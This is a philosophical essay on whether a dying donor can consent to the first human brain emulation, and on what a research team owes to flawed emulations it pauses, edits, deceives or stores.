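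An emulation experiment could copy some of these precautions, for example by testing on animals and keeping early runs short. But the team cannot slice a small part of Ana's brain first to see how she responds. She cannot withdraw after the scan, and if the emulation goes wrong, no doctor will know how to treat it. Her consent to an unmeasured risk would therefore be weaker than a drug volunteer's, unless the team could limit how bad the outcome might be. She could reasonably accept an unknown chance of distress if the team committed to pausing the run within a minute of detecting it, but if they also didn't know how long the distress would last, she would be agreeing to almost anything.

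The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose someone has one chance to become a vampire. Her vampire friends all say it is wonderful, but that no human can understand what it is like. The usual way to make a rational choice is to imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be, and weigh it by its probability. She can't do this, because she can't know what being a vampire is like until she becomes one, and by then she may want different things. Paul thinks some ordinary decisions, such as whether to have a first child, have the same structure.

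Becoming an emulation looks like an extreme case. A future parent can at least talk to other parents, although Paul doubts that this tells her what parenthood would be like for her. The first donor would have no earlier emulation to talk to. If Paul is right, knowing the probability of each outcome would not be enough for Ana, because she still would not know what the outcomes would be like for her.

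But this doesn't make consent impossible. Paul grants that a person can know that being eaten by a shark would be bad without having tried it. Ana has been frightened, confused and in pain, so she has some idea why a bad run would be bad, even if an emulation's confusion had no human equivalent. She is less able to picture a good outcome. Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like. Someone with an explorer's temperament might sign Ana's form for that reason and be well informed about what she was doing. Someone who signed because she expected her old life to resume would be in a worse position, since nobody could promise her that.

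### A scan that destroys the brain

Live Science's account of Sandberg's work compares making a human emulation to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of "success", because the scan would probably destroy the brain. The comparison is close if the method itself kills the donor. But unlike people who seek assisted suicide, most donors would be hoping to survive.

In Ana's case, the team waits until she is dead, so the scan doesn't kill her, but she may still lose something by it. If she chooses aid in dying so that the team can reach her brain in time, she gives up whatever days or weeks she had left. The scan also rules out repairing her brain in place, which the practitioners gave a 23% chance of being possible for people preserved by 2025.

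Waiting for death may also damage the brain, which creates pressure to start preservation earlier. In the physician survey, 44% supported starting before the heart stops in patients who had chosen medical assistance in dying, and 29% opposed it. Transplant medicine faces a similar question, though surgeons there know that the organs can help somebody. *A new proposal for organ donation sparks concern* (Stein, 2026) reports on a proposal to let patients who choose euthanasia die by the removal of their vital organs.

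Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, considers whether it could be rational to accept a destructive scan. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle, the philosopher who argues that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. If Searle is right, an upload has no conscious thoughts and the person who uploaded is dead. If the futurist Ray Kurzweil is right, the person survives with a faster and better mind. Agar thinks that someone who is 80% confident in Kurzweil's view should still refuse. He expects medicine to offer very long and healthy biological lives by the time uploading arrives, so people would be risking a great deal for a limited improvement.

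Whether uploading is worth the risk depends heavily on that last claim. Suppose death counts as 0, the life a person would have without uploading as 1, and the life of a successful upload as U. With a 20% chance of death, uploading is worth 0.8 × U on average, which is better than refusing if U is more than 1.25. Agar therefore has to argue that U is not much above 1. He points out that most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million satisfies most of their desires. He also suspects that someone whose mind was vastly enhanced might stop caring about the things she had valued, such as her children.

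Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might cause death is useless because it would forbid far too much. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar originally relied on such a rule and then conceded that the size of the risk matters. He now says the risk is large enough, because people should take seriously the possibility that equally well-informed opponents are right. He imagines an all-knowing being who offers a philosopher a small sum of money if the philosopher's main beliefs are true and death if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't take the bet. As the blog points out, this only restates the wager, though it also brings out how few people would stake their lives on a philosophical argument they accept.

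*Killed by Bad Philosophy* warns that refusing can be fatal too. To reach certain aneurysms, surgeons cool the brain, stopping patterned activity between neurons for up to an hour. In the essay's example, a patient turns down the operation because of a philosophical argument and dies. A real doctor would tell him about the hundreds of patients who have had the operation and gone on to live full lives. These cases are a good reply to anyone who thinks a person cannot survive a pause in brain activity, but they give less support to emulation, because those patients woke up with the same brains.

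Agar accepts that his argument changes for someone who is already dying. If the life Ana would give up is worth 0.001, a 1% chance of a life worth 1 on the same scale is ten times as valuable. He expects such cases to be rare because he thinks medicine will greatly extend life before anyone can upload. Philosophical Disquisitions answers that the exception depends on which treatments exist when the person has to choose. Ana has no cure, so the exception applies to her, and it would apply to most early donors if companies recruit the terminally ill.

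But the wager leaves out the possibility that Ana survives in distress, as she may have in run 2. Agar distinguishes only between surviving uploading and not surviving it. Suppose Ana has a 1% chance of a life worth 1 and a 10% chance of a bad life worth −0.5. The scan is then worth 0.01 − 0.05, or −0.04 on average, and she would be better off dying without it. These numbers are invented too, but they show why "she has nothing to lose" is a bad argument for accepting a dying volunteer. It is true only if the team can prevent the bad outcome or end it quickly. If the emulation is somebody else, that person would suffer the bad life, and Ana probably can't accept it on their behalf.

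### Hope of survival

Patients who join a trial often believe its purpose is to treat them, even after someone has explained that it isn't. Psychiatrists named this the therapeutic misconception in the 1980s. The first trials of a cancer drug mainly look for a safe dose, and many people join them expecting to get better. A dying donor would be especially prone to the same mistake, since an emulation might be her only hope and the team would be talking about waking her up.

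Even a well-informed person can be more confident than the evidence allows. In 2018 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, paid Nectome $10,000 to join its waiting list for brain preservation. In *Afterlife*, Costandi (2026) quotes him as saying "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud", and notes that the company still does not provide the service.

Surveys offer some evidence about how ordinary people would decide. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024), 38% of 128 people said they would upload if their body were dying. In a 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter had said yes, and almost twice as many had said no. Respondents were most attracted by being there for loved ones after death. They worried most about mental abuse or torture, followed by life losing its meaning. Most were also concerned that the upload would not truly be them, and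 only a minority thought of it as a direct continuation of their old life.

These people don't sound blinded by hope, but they weren't dying, and they answered after watching clips about two fictional characters who both wake up as uploads. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how the clips affected their answers. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of how beliefs about meaning and the afterlife predict approval of uploading, used a story in which a researcher's body collapses and he "then wakes up inside the computer", so readers didn't have to wonder whether he survives. Both studies measure what people think of uploading when it works, but Ana has to decide without knowing whether it will.

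Hope can undermine consent by changing what a donor believes, but it doesn't invalidate consent by itself. A patient can accept a desperate operation while fully understanding that it will probably fail, and having no good alternative doesn't make her choice involuntary. To check whether hope has changed Ana's beliefs, the team could ask her to explain in her own words what will probably happen and what a bad run might involve. If she can describe only the reunion with her family, she isn't yet able to consent. Ideally, the person asking would have no stake in her answer.

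### Donors who agreed to something else

The first human emulation may come from a preserved brain already in storage rather than from someone like Ana. The Cryonics Institute alone keeps more than 250 "patients", according to Costandi. Researchers who wanted material for an early scan might turn to such brains first.

Most of these people signed something, but what they agreed to varies. Members who sign the American Cryonics Society's *Consent for Cryopreservation* accept an "experimental procedure" in the hope that future medicine will restore their "life, identity, and health". The form is clear about the uncertainty, but it doesn't settle whether a computer model would count as restoring these. McKenzie and colleagues mention a survey in which only about half of cryonicists thought their emulation would be the same person in the respects they cared about. For many of the others, emulation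 could mean destroying the brain they had paid to protect and giving their memories to someone else.

Alcor's *Cryopreservation Agreement* lets the cryonics provider amend the terms at its sole discretion and, in certain circumstances, override a member's choice between preserving the whole body and preserving only the head or brain. Some flexibility is sensible in an arrangement that may last for centuries, but a general agreement to whatever terms a company later adopts is weak evidence that a member would have agreed to emulation, and much weaker evidence that she would have agreed to be the first to try it. *Revival of Alcor Patients* lists emulation as one of three possible routes to revival, alongside repairing the brain in place and scanning it in order to restore it. It says that emulations will probably help test revival methods. It also says that any method must be tested on human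 subjects before it is used on patients, so signing up as a patient does not amount to volunteering as a test subject.

Others never signed anything themselves. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page has separate forms for next of kin who want to preserve a loved one, and Alcor (2008) provides a form on which a guardian can consent to a child's preservation. A family with minutes or hours to act may have good reason to keep a possibility open. Preservation by itself runs no model and creates nobody, so it commits the dead person to much less than emulation would, and the family's permission for it should not later be treated as permission to emulate her.

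Tissue for brain mapping raises the same question on a smaller scale. The mapped cubic millimetre of human brain came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Costandi reports that it contained some 57,000 cells and produced 1,400 terabytes of images, but nobody could recreate the patient's mind from it. The Human Genome Project is a closer comparison, since its donors could not withdraw their DNA sequences from a public database. If the first human emulations are generic, as Schons expects, researchers may build them from measurements of many people who thought they were helping to cure a disease. Each would have contributed very little, but some might have refused on religious grounds had they known they were helping to make a mind.

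Whole brains are a more serious matter, and some are already being used in ways that few donors can have pictured. Irzyk (2026), in *This Week In Science*, describes how the company Bexorg takes brains from people who left their bodies to science and pumps oxygenated fluid through them. The brains show minimal coordinated firing, and the company keeps them under anaesthetic to reduce their electrical activity further. Prada (2026), in *Why This Biotech Company Is Keeping Bodiless Human Brains Alive in a Lab*, notes that this can begin within hours of death. The donors did agree to research, and requiring separate consent for every experiment would be unreasonable, but a general agreement covers only the kinds of use that a donor could reasonably have expected, and running her mind is not one of them. If a later team scanned such a brain and the emulation worked, whoever woke up might remember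 agreeing to donate a body to science but not agreeing to be emulated.

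## Whether the donor can consent for the emulation

Unlike someone who had left her brain to science, Ana's emulation would remember reading the consent form and signing it. That suggests a short answer to the complaint that nobody asked the emulation before starting it:

1. The emulation is Ana.
2. A competent adult can agree now to something that will happen to her later, and her agreement still holds when the time comes.
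3. Ana agreed to the experiment.
4. So the emulation has agreed to it.

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argues along these lines in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, a 2011 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. She writes about "mindclones", which software would build from records of a person's life, but they raise much the same question of consent as brain scans. Rothblatt thinks a mindclone and its original are one person, so the original's request is sufficient consent. She compares mindcloning to plastic surgery, which people may have once or twenty-two times, even if their friends can hardly recognise them afterwards. In her view, if the mindclone suffers, the suffering happens to somebody who already existed and chose to take the risk.

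Even if Ana's own consent was as good as possible, the argument works only if the emulation is Ana and her consent can bind it.

### Is the emulation Ana?

On the bodily view of personal identity, Ana survives only if enough of her brain survives. The team has sliced her brain, so no emulation is Ana, however well it works.

The main alternative is psychological continuity, which Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defines using links such as remembering an experience the earlier person had or carrying out an intention she formed. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many of these links as nearly everybody has from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Such a chain can make a woman of eighty the same person as a girl of ten whose life she has mostly forgotten.

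Philosophers disagree about what has to cause the links. Memories normally last because the brain lasts. If they must last in that way, the emulation isn't Ana, but if any reliable cause will do, a good emulation can be her. Parfit doubts the choice matters much. He argues that if artificial eyes gave a blind man the same visual experiences as natural ones, he would have something just as good as sight, whether or not people agreed to call it seeing.

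Even the more generous version fits some runs better than others. The emulation in run 3 has Ana's memories and character. In run 1, the model's activity never resembled that of Ana's brain, so if anyone was there, that person may have had almost nothing of Ana's mind. The more a fault damages memory and character, the weaker the case that Ana signed on the emulation's behalf.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, extends his chip-replacement argument from consciousness to survival. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. No single replacement seems likely to kill Dave, so he seems to survive them all. If he would survive the same process over a few hours, or a few seconds, it is hard to see why replacing everything at once should be different. An opponent can answer that the intermediate stages matter, much as a gradually repaired ship remains the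 same ship but a duplicate built from scratch does not. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before accepting a destructive scan himself.

Other philosophers are divided too. In a 2009 survey he cites, 34% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. Two thirds of those who favoured the psychological view thought a person would survive a teletransporter, compared with 12% of those who favoured the biological view.

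### More than one Ana

In one of Parfit's stories, a traveller often goes to Mars by teletransporter. One day, a new model of the machine makes a replica of him on Mars but leaves him alive on Earth with a damaged heart, and he learns that he has a few days to live. He talks to his replica by video link. The replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. But when the traveller pinches himself, the replica feels nothing, and it seems obvious that they are two people.

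Suppose Ana survives a non-destructive scan. Her emulation wakes up terrified in the next room, and Ana, who feels fine, tells the team to carry on. It would be absurd to treat Ana's instruction as the emulation's consent. A similar problem arises without a surviving donor if the team keeps run 2 paused while run 3 continues, because both emulations remember being Ana but not being each other.

| View | Ana survives the scan | Ana is dead; runs 2 and 3 both exist |
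|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | The survivor is Ana | Neither is Ana |
| Psychological continuity, any reliable cause, no branching | Strictly, neither is Ana | Strictly, neither is Ana |
| Closest continuer | The survivor is Ana | Whichever is more like her, probably run 3 |
| Survival without identity | Ana survives as both | Ana survives as both |

The ban on branching exists because one person cannot be identical to two. If both emulations were Ana, they would also have to be identical to each other. On the closest-continuer view, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. The emulation in run 2 might then be Ana until the team started run 3, and stop being her after that. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts in this way. It seems even less acceptable for consent, because whether the emulation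 in run 2 had agreed to the experiment can't depend on what the team did later on another computer.

Chalmers also sets out an argument against survival that applies well to consent. If the upload isn't Dave while Dave is alive, there is no reason to think it would be Dave once he is dead. By the same reasoning, if Ana's signature doesn't bind an emulation while she is alive, destroying her brain shouldn't make the signature binding.

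Chalmers thinks the best reply for someone who believes in survival is to treat the scan as a split. Parfit holds that when one person divides into two, she is identical to neither, but her relation to each contains what matters in survival. On this view, Ana would have reason before the scan to care about each emulation roughly as she cares about her own future, and her wishes would carry some weight for each. But only her wishes from before the split would count. After it, Ana cannot consent to anything for the emulation, and the emulation in run 3 cannot consent to anything for the one in run 2.

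In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater rejects Chalmers's case for uploading. He argues that a person could be uploaded only if a mind were an abstract thing, like a book that can have many copies. In that case, all three runs might be Ana. But spilling coffee on one copy of a book leaves the others clean, and the distress in run 2 would likewise belong to run 2 alone.

Parfit thinks some questions about identity are empty. If a club stops meeting and some of its members start a club with the same name years later, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even if people know everything that happened. If the question of whether the emulation is Ana is also empty, a team that relied on "the emulation is Ana" would be relying on a choice of words. It would do better to ask how strongly the emulation is connected to her, which is a matter of degree.

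### What ordinary people think they owe

Most of this debate concerns memory, but people may care more about moral character. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, ran two online experiments with American adults, 290 in the first and 288 in the second. Each participant thought of somebody close to them, then read a story in which a mad scientist swaps that person's brain with a stranger's. In one version, the patient with that person's brain thinks and acts as that person always did. In another, both patients lose all their memories, and in another, their moral consciences.

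Participants said which patient, if either, was really their loved one. In the first experiment, they then chose who should get the only dose of a life-saving injection. In the second, they chose whom to take home and nurse until death.

| Response | No mental change | Memories lost | Conscience lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the patient with the loved one's brain is the real one | 76% | 63% | 51% |
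| Experiment 1: would save that patient | 81% | 86% | 67% |
| Experiment 1: would save neither | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Experiment 2: the patient with the loved one's brain is the real one | 65% | 60% | 59% |
| Experiment 2: would care for that patient | 76% | 61% | 63% |
| Experiment 2: would care for neither | 16% | 28% | 32% |

In the first experiment, a patient's loss of conscience weakened people's sense of duty more than the loss of every memory did. In the second, each loss weakened it by about the same amount, and Everett and colleagues cannot explain why the results differed. In every version, most people still chose the patient with the loved one's brain.

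The loved one's brain survived in all these stories, so the results may not carry over to software. The experiments also asked what people owe to someone who has changed, not whether the person could have consented on behalf of her changed self. The results still suggest that Ana's family, the natural advocates for her emulation, might abandon it if it woke up cold or cruel, even though it could suffer as much as any other.

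### Can Ana bind her later self?

People often consent in advance to things that will happen when they are unable to consent. If a patient signs a consent form before surgery, the surgeon doesn't need to wake her and ask again. Cases are harder when the later person objects.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) discusses another of Parfit's examples. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. He is afraid that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, whatever he says later. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she can reasonably see herself as bound by her promise to the young man, who no longer exists to release her.

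Beck objects that, on Parfit's own account, nobody can bind somebody else with a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. The same objection applies to a team that tries to hold an emulation to Ana's signature. If the emulation is close enough to Ana to count as her, it can change its mind as she could have, and if it is too different to count as her, she had no power to commit it.

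Doctors face a similar problem with advance directives, the instructions people leave for their care in case they lose the ability to decide. In the best-known example, a woman called Margo has Alzheimer's disease and seems to enjoy her days, but when she was well she asked not to have her life prolonged in that condition. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought her doctors should do as she had asked. As Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives*, Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a favourite food, from critical interests, which make a life better or worse as a whole. He thought critical interests generally mattered more, and that respecting Margo's autonomy meant respecting her earlier decision.

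Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that doctors should sometimes disregard an instruction to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it. People sign such instructions partly out of fear, and Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, notes that they often say they wouldn't want to live with dementia. A donor is more likely to sign out of hope, but she too is deciding about a life she hasn't experienced.

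Even Dworkin's position offers little support for overruling a competent emulation. The Prindle Institute explains that arguments like his give priority to Margo's earlier wishes because she can no longer shape her life according to her own values. The emulation in run 3 still can, so if it refuses to continue, it is in the same position as a healthy woman who has revoked her directive.

Run 2 is closer to Margo's case because the emulation may be too confused to decide anything. Someone who agreed with Dworkin might say that the team should finish the run because contributing to science was one of Ana's critical interests. But Dresser's concern for the present patient has even more force here than in Margo's case, because following Margo's directive would shorten a life she enjoys, whereas following Ana's signature would prolong distress that the emulation wants to end. *Personal Identity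 and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that a directive loses authority when the later individual is only weakly connected to the person who wrote it. That would apply to a badly flawed emulation, which is another reason to give the signature less weight.

Advance directives also have a different purpose from Ana's form. According to UVA Law's *Dresser*, a report of one of her lectures, they grew out of efforts in the 1960s and 1970s to stop new technology from keeping patients alive for too long. They mostly let people refuse what doctors would otherwise do to them. Ana's form would instead give researchers permission to do something to a person who might later object.

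### An emulation that remembers signing and refuses

A research volunteer has the right to withdraw without giving a reason, even if she promised to stay. Ana could not have signed away this right, so if the emulation is Ana, it has had the same right since it woke up. Rothblatt's claim that Ana and the emulation are one person might justify starting a run, but it does not justify continuing over the emulation's objections.

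A defender of binding consent might cite Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. Some psychiatric patients similarly ask doctors to treat them during their next episode even if they refuse treatment then. Such arrangements are defensible when they protect the person who made them and she will soon be well enough to judge them for herself. Ana might reasonably ask the team to ignore a minute of panic while the emulation got its bearings, but she could not use the same reasoning to authorise a day of distress that would help only the engineers.

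If the emulation in run 3 says, "I remember signing, but I don't want to do this," the team owes it to the emulation to stop the tests and explain its situation honestly. The team also has to ask what the emulation wants next, because asking to leave an experiment is not asking to be switched off. *How should we treat our future selves?* proposes that a future self has a right to an "open present", in which she can act on her own principles. If that is right, Ana should not have agreed to terms that left her emulation only a choice between more tests and deletion.

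The emulation would also know more than Ana did when she signed, because it would know what being an emulation is like. This is the reverse of Margo's case, where part of the reason to listen to her earlier self is that it understood her situation better than she does now. If Ana's emulation refuses, its refusal may be the first well-informed decision anyone has made about the experiment.

The emulation's refusal might still come from a fault, such as a badly modelled stress response, but people also often change their minds once something has started. A volunteer who panics halfway through an MRI scan and asks to come out is still the same person, and the staff let her out before they discuss why she panicked. The team would have an incentive to assume a fault. Since Ana agreed to the experiment, engineers could treat an emulation that refuses as a bad copy and correct it until it agrees.

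### A proxy for someone new

If the emulation is a new person, Ana's signature is only one person's agreement on behalf of another. In this case, Rothblatt thinks an ethics committee could consent for the mindclone, as parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn. Someone else has to decide because a person can't decide whether to be born. She adds that the proxy must have the patient's best interests in mind and must not care mainly about the experiment's success.

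Her own condition is very hard to meet. A sick newborn needs treatment, but the new person doesn't exist before run 1, and Shiffrin's point is that someone who doesn't exist yet doesn't need saving from anything. A proxy could refuse on its behalf if its life was likely to be miserable. It is much less clear how a proxy could say that starting was in its best interests, particularly when the run was mainly meant to find out what was wrong with the model. American rules generally let parents enter a child in research that offers the child no benefit only if the risk is small, and nobody could say the risk of run 1 was small.

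The committee is also a doubtful choice of proxy. In ordinary research with children, a review board decides whether the study may go ahead, partly by weighing the risks against the value of the knowledge, and the parents decide separately about their own child. A board that did both jobs would have to represent the subject while also weighing the subject's risks against the value of the research. An independent guardian would be better, and Rothblatt suggests an attorney or a specially certified psychiatrist as alternatives. Ana would know more than any of them about what the emulation would likely want, but she would have her own reasons for wanting it to exist.

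To reduce the harm that a proxy has to consider, Rothblatt proposes building a mindclone in stages:

1. Developers create the ability to reason, including about morality, without any self-awareness. They run many simulations and compare its reasoning with the original person's.
2. They add feelings in a "black box" with no self attached, and use instruments to check them.
3. They add the original person's memories and habits of thought.
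4. They connect these parts with a "consciousness bridge". The first approval would cover only a small part of each and a brief period, and later approvals would extend this if the results were good.

She compares the last stage to the gradual dosing in drug trials. She accepts that developers may still create "some tortured minds" by accident, and wants them to promptly switch any mindclone that is in serious trouble into a sleep mode.

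Starting with brief runs makes sense for emulation too. The earlier stages don't suit it well, because a scan copies a whole brain, and Ana's brain doesn't store her reasoning, feelings and memories in separate parts that engineers could switch on in turn. The plan also assumes that feelings without a self cannot amount to suffering. Rothblatt takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and applies it to most animals, whose pain she says can "hurt like hell" without anyone to suffer it. Most people who have seen an injured dog would reject that, and if they are right, her second stage could be the cruellest.

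Rothblatt doubts that committees will be involved early enough. She expects regulators to dismiss the first mindclones as "just code" until some persuade the public that they are conscious. By then, the mindclones that most needed a proxy would have gone without one.

### Would it have agreed, and will it be glad?

Doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim because they can't ask him, he would almost certainly agree, and waiting would harm him. The team can't ask the emulation either, and Ana's signature is fairly good evidence that someone with her mind would agree. But waiting wouldn't harm anyone, because images of a brain can stay in storage for decades.

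The answer would also depend on what the team told this imaginary person. Ana accepted an experiment with unknown odds, but she would probably have refused if told that she would wake up in run 2. The team might reply that it didn't know which run would go badly, which is a reasonable defence if a single person was taking a gamble across all three runs. But if each run produces a different person, the emulation in run 2 suffered the bad result without ever having had a chance of being the one in run 3.

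Another possible justification is the emulation's approval after the fact, but this covers at most its own run. If the emulation in run 3 says it is delighted that the team went ahead, it may have no complaint. That doesn't settle whether the emulation in run 2 has one, just as one patient's gratitude doesn't settle another patient's claim against the same surgeon.

Asking only the emulations that work also makes the experiment look better than it was. Suppose a team starts 100 runs, 40 go well, and 38 of those 40 emulations say they are glad to exist. The team can truthfully report 95% approval among the emulations it asked, although only 38 of the 100 runs produced anyone who approved. Any real survey would have the same gap, because it would miss objections from emulations that cannot communicate.

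An emulation can also approve of its creation too readily. McKenzie and colleagues quote a respondent who pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic "by definition". Enthusiasm after a year of living as an emulation would therefore mean much more than enthusiasm in the first minute, which mainly shows that the copying worked. Bostrom and Shulman's worry about minds designed to approve of their creation applies even if nobody intends that result, because engineers who keep correcting a model until it is calm and cooperative also select for an emulation that won't complain.

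The most relevant endorsement would come from the run 2 emulation itself, if the team repaired it and it said it was glad they had continued. But the repair might have changed its judgement as well as its distress. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes after seeing the effects. In run 2, the team would wake the version that was in distress, show it the repaired version, and ask whether it agreed to the repair.

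## Stopping, altering and discarding flawed emulations

A team can ask an emulation about its own repair only if the emulation is lucid enough to answer, and many decisions would come before that point or concern emulations too damaged to answer. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) explores such decisions through an invented emulation called Emma. A company builds her from thousands of people's brain scans and adjusts her by trial and error until she is safe and useful enough to sell. Like Ana's runs, Emma is incoherent at first, then seems to be dreaming or psychotic, and finally thinks clearly.

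Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company wrongs her. Some of them, such as making her work without pay and denying her a vote, arise only once an emulation has a place in the economy. But in the first week of testing, a team could make an emulation suffer, deceive it or destroy it.

### Starting a brain without a body

The simplest first test would be to run the brain model alone, because a simulated body is a large project in itself. According to io9, an emulated brain could not work properly without a body and surroundings. It might not be conscious at all, or it might be conscious with nothing to see, hear or touch. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie in bed wearing frosted goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips. Most gave up within a few days, and many hallucinated. Those students knew what was happening and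 could leave, which might not be true of an emulated person. Missing signals can also hurt, as they seem to when amputees feel pain in a limb they no longer have.

Researchers disagree about how good the body must be. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the view that a brain needs a close copy of its old body to stay stable and keep its learned skills. Another view is that any body that gives sensible feedback will do, if the emulation can adapt to it. Even if the second view is right, the emulation would have to live through the adaptation period.

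Bradley and Saad object to causing suffering that is avoidable and not mainly for the sufferer's benefit. They don't think causing suffering is always wrong, since surgery and running a race also hurt. Starting a lucid emulation without a body to save a few months of work would cause the kind of suffering they object to. If the distress in run 2 came from a body that the team had built as well as anyone could, this objection would be much weaker, though the emulation could still complain that nobody should have started it.

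### Letting the emulation think it is in hospital

Ana's last memories are of being terminally ill, so a simulated hospital room would be a natural place for the emulation to wake up. A simulated nurse might tell it that it is Ana, recovering from an operation. The team might do this to prevent panic, or to see whether the emulation behaves as Ana would have. Ana knew about the experiment, so her emulation might guess the truth, but an emulation of someone who had left her brain to Alzheimer's research would have no reason to doubt the nurse.

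The company in Bradley and Saad's story constantly deceives Emma. For instance, it makes her think she has escaped to find out what she would do if she were free. Bradley and Saad argue that people can object to deception on this scale that is not mainly for her benefit without believing that all lying is wrong. The nurse's lie is smaller and might be kind. Doctors don't give a patient all the bad news in the first minute after a coma, and carers sometimes go along with the false beliefs of people with dementia.

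However, the lie also removes the emulation's right to refuse. If it believes it is a patient, it will agree to memory tests as part of its supposed treatment, and it can't withdraw from an experiment it doesn't know about. Ana could agree in advance to a few minutes of deception, much as volunteers in psychology studies agree to learn the true purpose afterwards, but her agreement would not justify weeks of it.

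In run 1, the model probably couldn't understand a sentence, so the team could hardly have deceived it. In run 2, the hospital story would be cruel, because the emulation is right when it says that something is wrong. A nurse who replied that the operation had gone well would be teaching it to distrust its own mind. The team could instead tell it that it is an emulation made from Ana's brain, that the model has a fault, and that they are going to pause it while they look for the cause. They don't need to tell it whether it is Ana, since they don't know.

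### Editing out the distress

Suppose an overactive stress response caused the distress in run 2. The team could find and correct the faulty setting, or leave it alone and block the signals that produce fear. It could also adjust the model until the emulation stopped complaining, without knowing whether it still felt afraid. All three might look the same on a screen, and Bradley and Saad point out that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which it could do without preventing the suffering itself.

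Correcting the setting is the option closest to ordinary medicine, and the emulation would probably agree to it if it could. Blocking fear is more like sedation. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg said virtual painkillers might be "way better than real painkillers" because engineers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Bradley and Saad are less hopeful, since they expect that disabling Emma's pain centre would impair her functioning. They also note that her early brain states lie so far outside the human range that neuroscientists might not recognise suffering in them. Blocking pain would also not relieve confusion or grief.

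Silencing the complaint would be the worst of these, because the emulation might go on suffering with no way to tell anyone. If the emulation stopped complaining because the team had deleted its belief that the team was mistreating it, Bradley and Saad would call this brainwashing, which means changing someone's beliefs by bypassing the processes by which she normally forms them. They think doing this to a human would plainly be wrong.

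A large enough edit might not preserve the person. If the team rewrote most of a frightened emulation's memories and character to calm it, the resulting person might have little connection with the original. The edit would then need the same justification as a deletion, even though the program never stopped running.

The team might instead reset run 2 to a moment before the distress began. Live Science asks whether it would be acceptable to make an emulated mind suffer if someone could delete the memory afterwards. Some sedatives stop patients from forming memories, but a surgeon who used one instead of an anaesthetic would still be torturing the patient. A reset could spare the emulation bad memories, but the distress would still have happened, and the emulation would no longer know it had grounds for complaint.

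### Pausing a run, and leaving it paused

Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad partly because it may involve suffering, and partly because it is always "the irreversible stopping of experience and identity". A pause also stops experience, but the team can reverse it. When the team paused run 2, the distress ended at once. If the team resumes the run a week later, the emulation will not have noticed the gap. Human medicine has no equally good way to pause a patient, since someone in an induced coma keeps ageing and may get pneumonia.

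Long pauses do more harm. The emulation might wake to find that its friends had died and that Ana's young daughter was older than Ana had ever been. It would have lost those years with them even though it had not experienced the time passing.

A pause that never ends has the same result as death, but nobody can be sure at the time that it will never end. The team can at least estimate how likely it is that anyone will resume the run. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the saved state will be lost because the company or its storage fails. The chance that the saved state still exists is about 36% after 50 years and about 13% after 100. The 2% is invented, but any steady yearly risk compounds in the same way.

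Somebody also needs a reason to repair the stored emulation. The engineers have a strong reason to repair run 2 while it is their best attempt. Once run 3 works, repairing run 2 will teach them little, so their success makes it less likely that the emulation in run 2 will ever wake up. Live Science reports that it is uncertain whether scientists may store a flawed emulation while they try to make a better version. That seems to depend on whether they intend to use what they learn to help the stored one. If they do, the pause is part of its treatment, but if they stop looking for a repair and don't arrange for anyone else to look, the lack of a formal decision to end its life makes little difference to the emulation, and they have abandoned a patient in a coma.

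### Patients without a cure

Sandberg told Live Science that his main worry about early human emulations is that flawed scans will produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". In his 2014 paper, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he argues that it is wrong to pull the plug on an emulation if it would be wrong to do so to a biological human in the same condition. He therefore thinks incurable emulation patients might accumulate and use up resources while "not contributing anything to refining the technology".

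The team's duty to such patients is stronger than a stranger's, because the team caused the damage and controls everything the patients need. Schwitzgebel and Garza, whom Chomanski quotes, think that someone with "godlike powers" over a simulated world has "the obligations of a god" towards those who live in it. The same conclusion follows from ordinary cases, such as that of a driver who injures a pedestrian and therefore owes her more than bystanders do.

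The duty could be very expensive. Schons estimates that one human-scale run would need 20,000 graphics processors, so ten patients would need 200,000. Storing the patients without running them would cost far less. At four bytes per synapse, a brain's several hundred trillion synapses would take up one or two petabytes, which any laboratory that could afford the run could also afford to store. A team short of money would therefore be tempted to pause its patients whether or not this was good for them. Pausing helps an emulation in constant distress, but one that was badly confused and mostly content, like Margo with her dementia, would lose a life it enjoyed.

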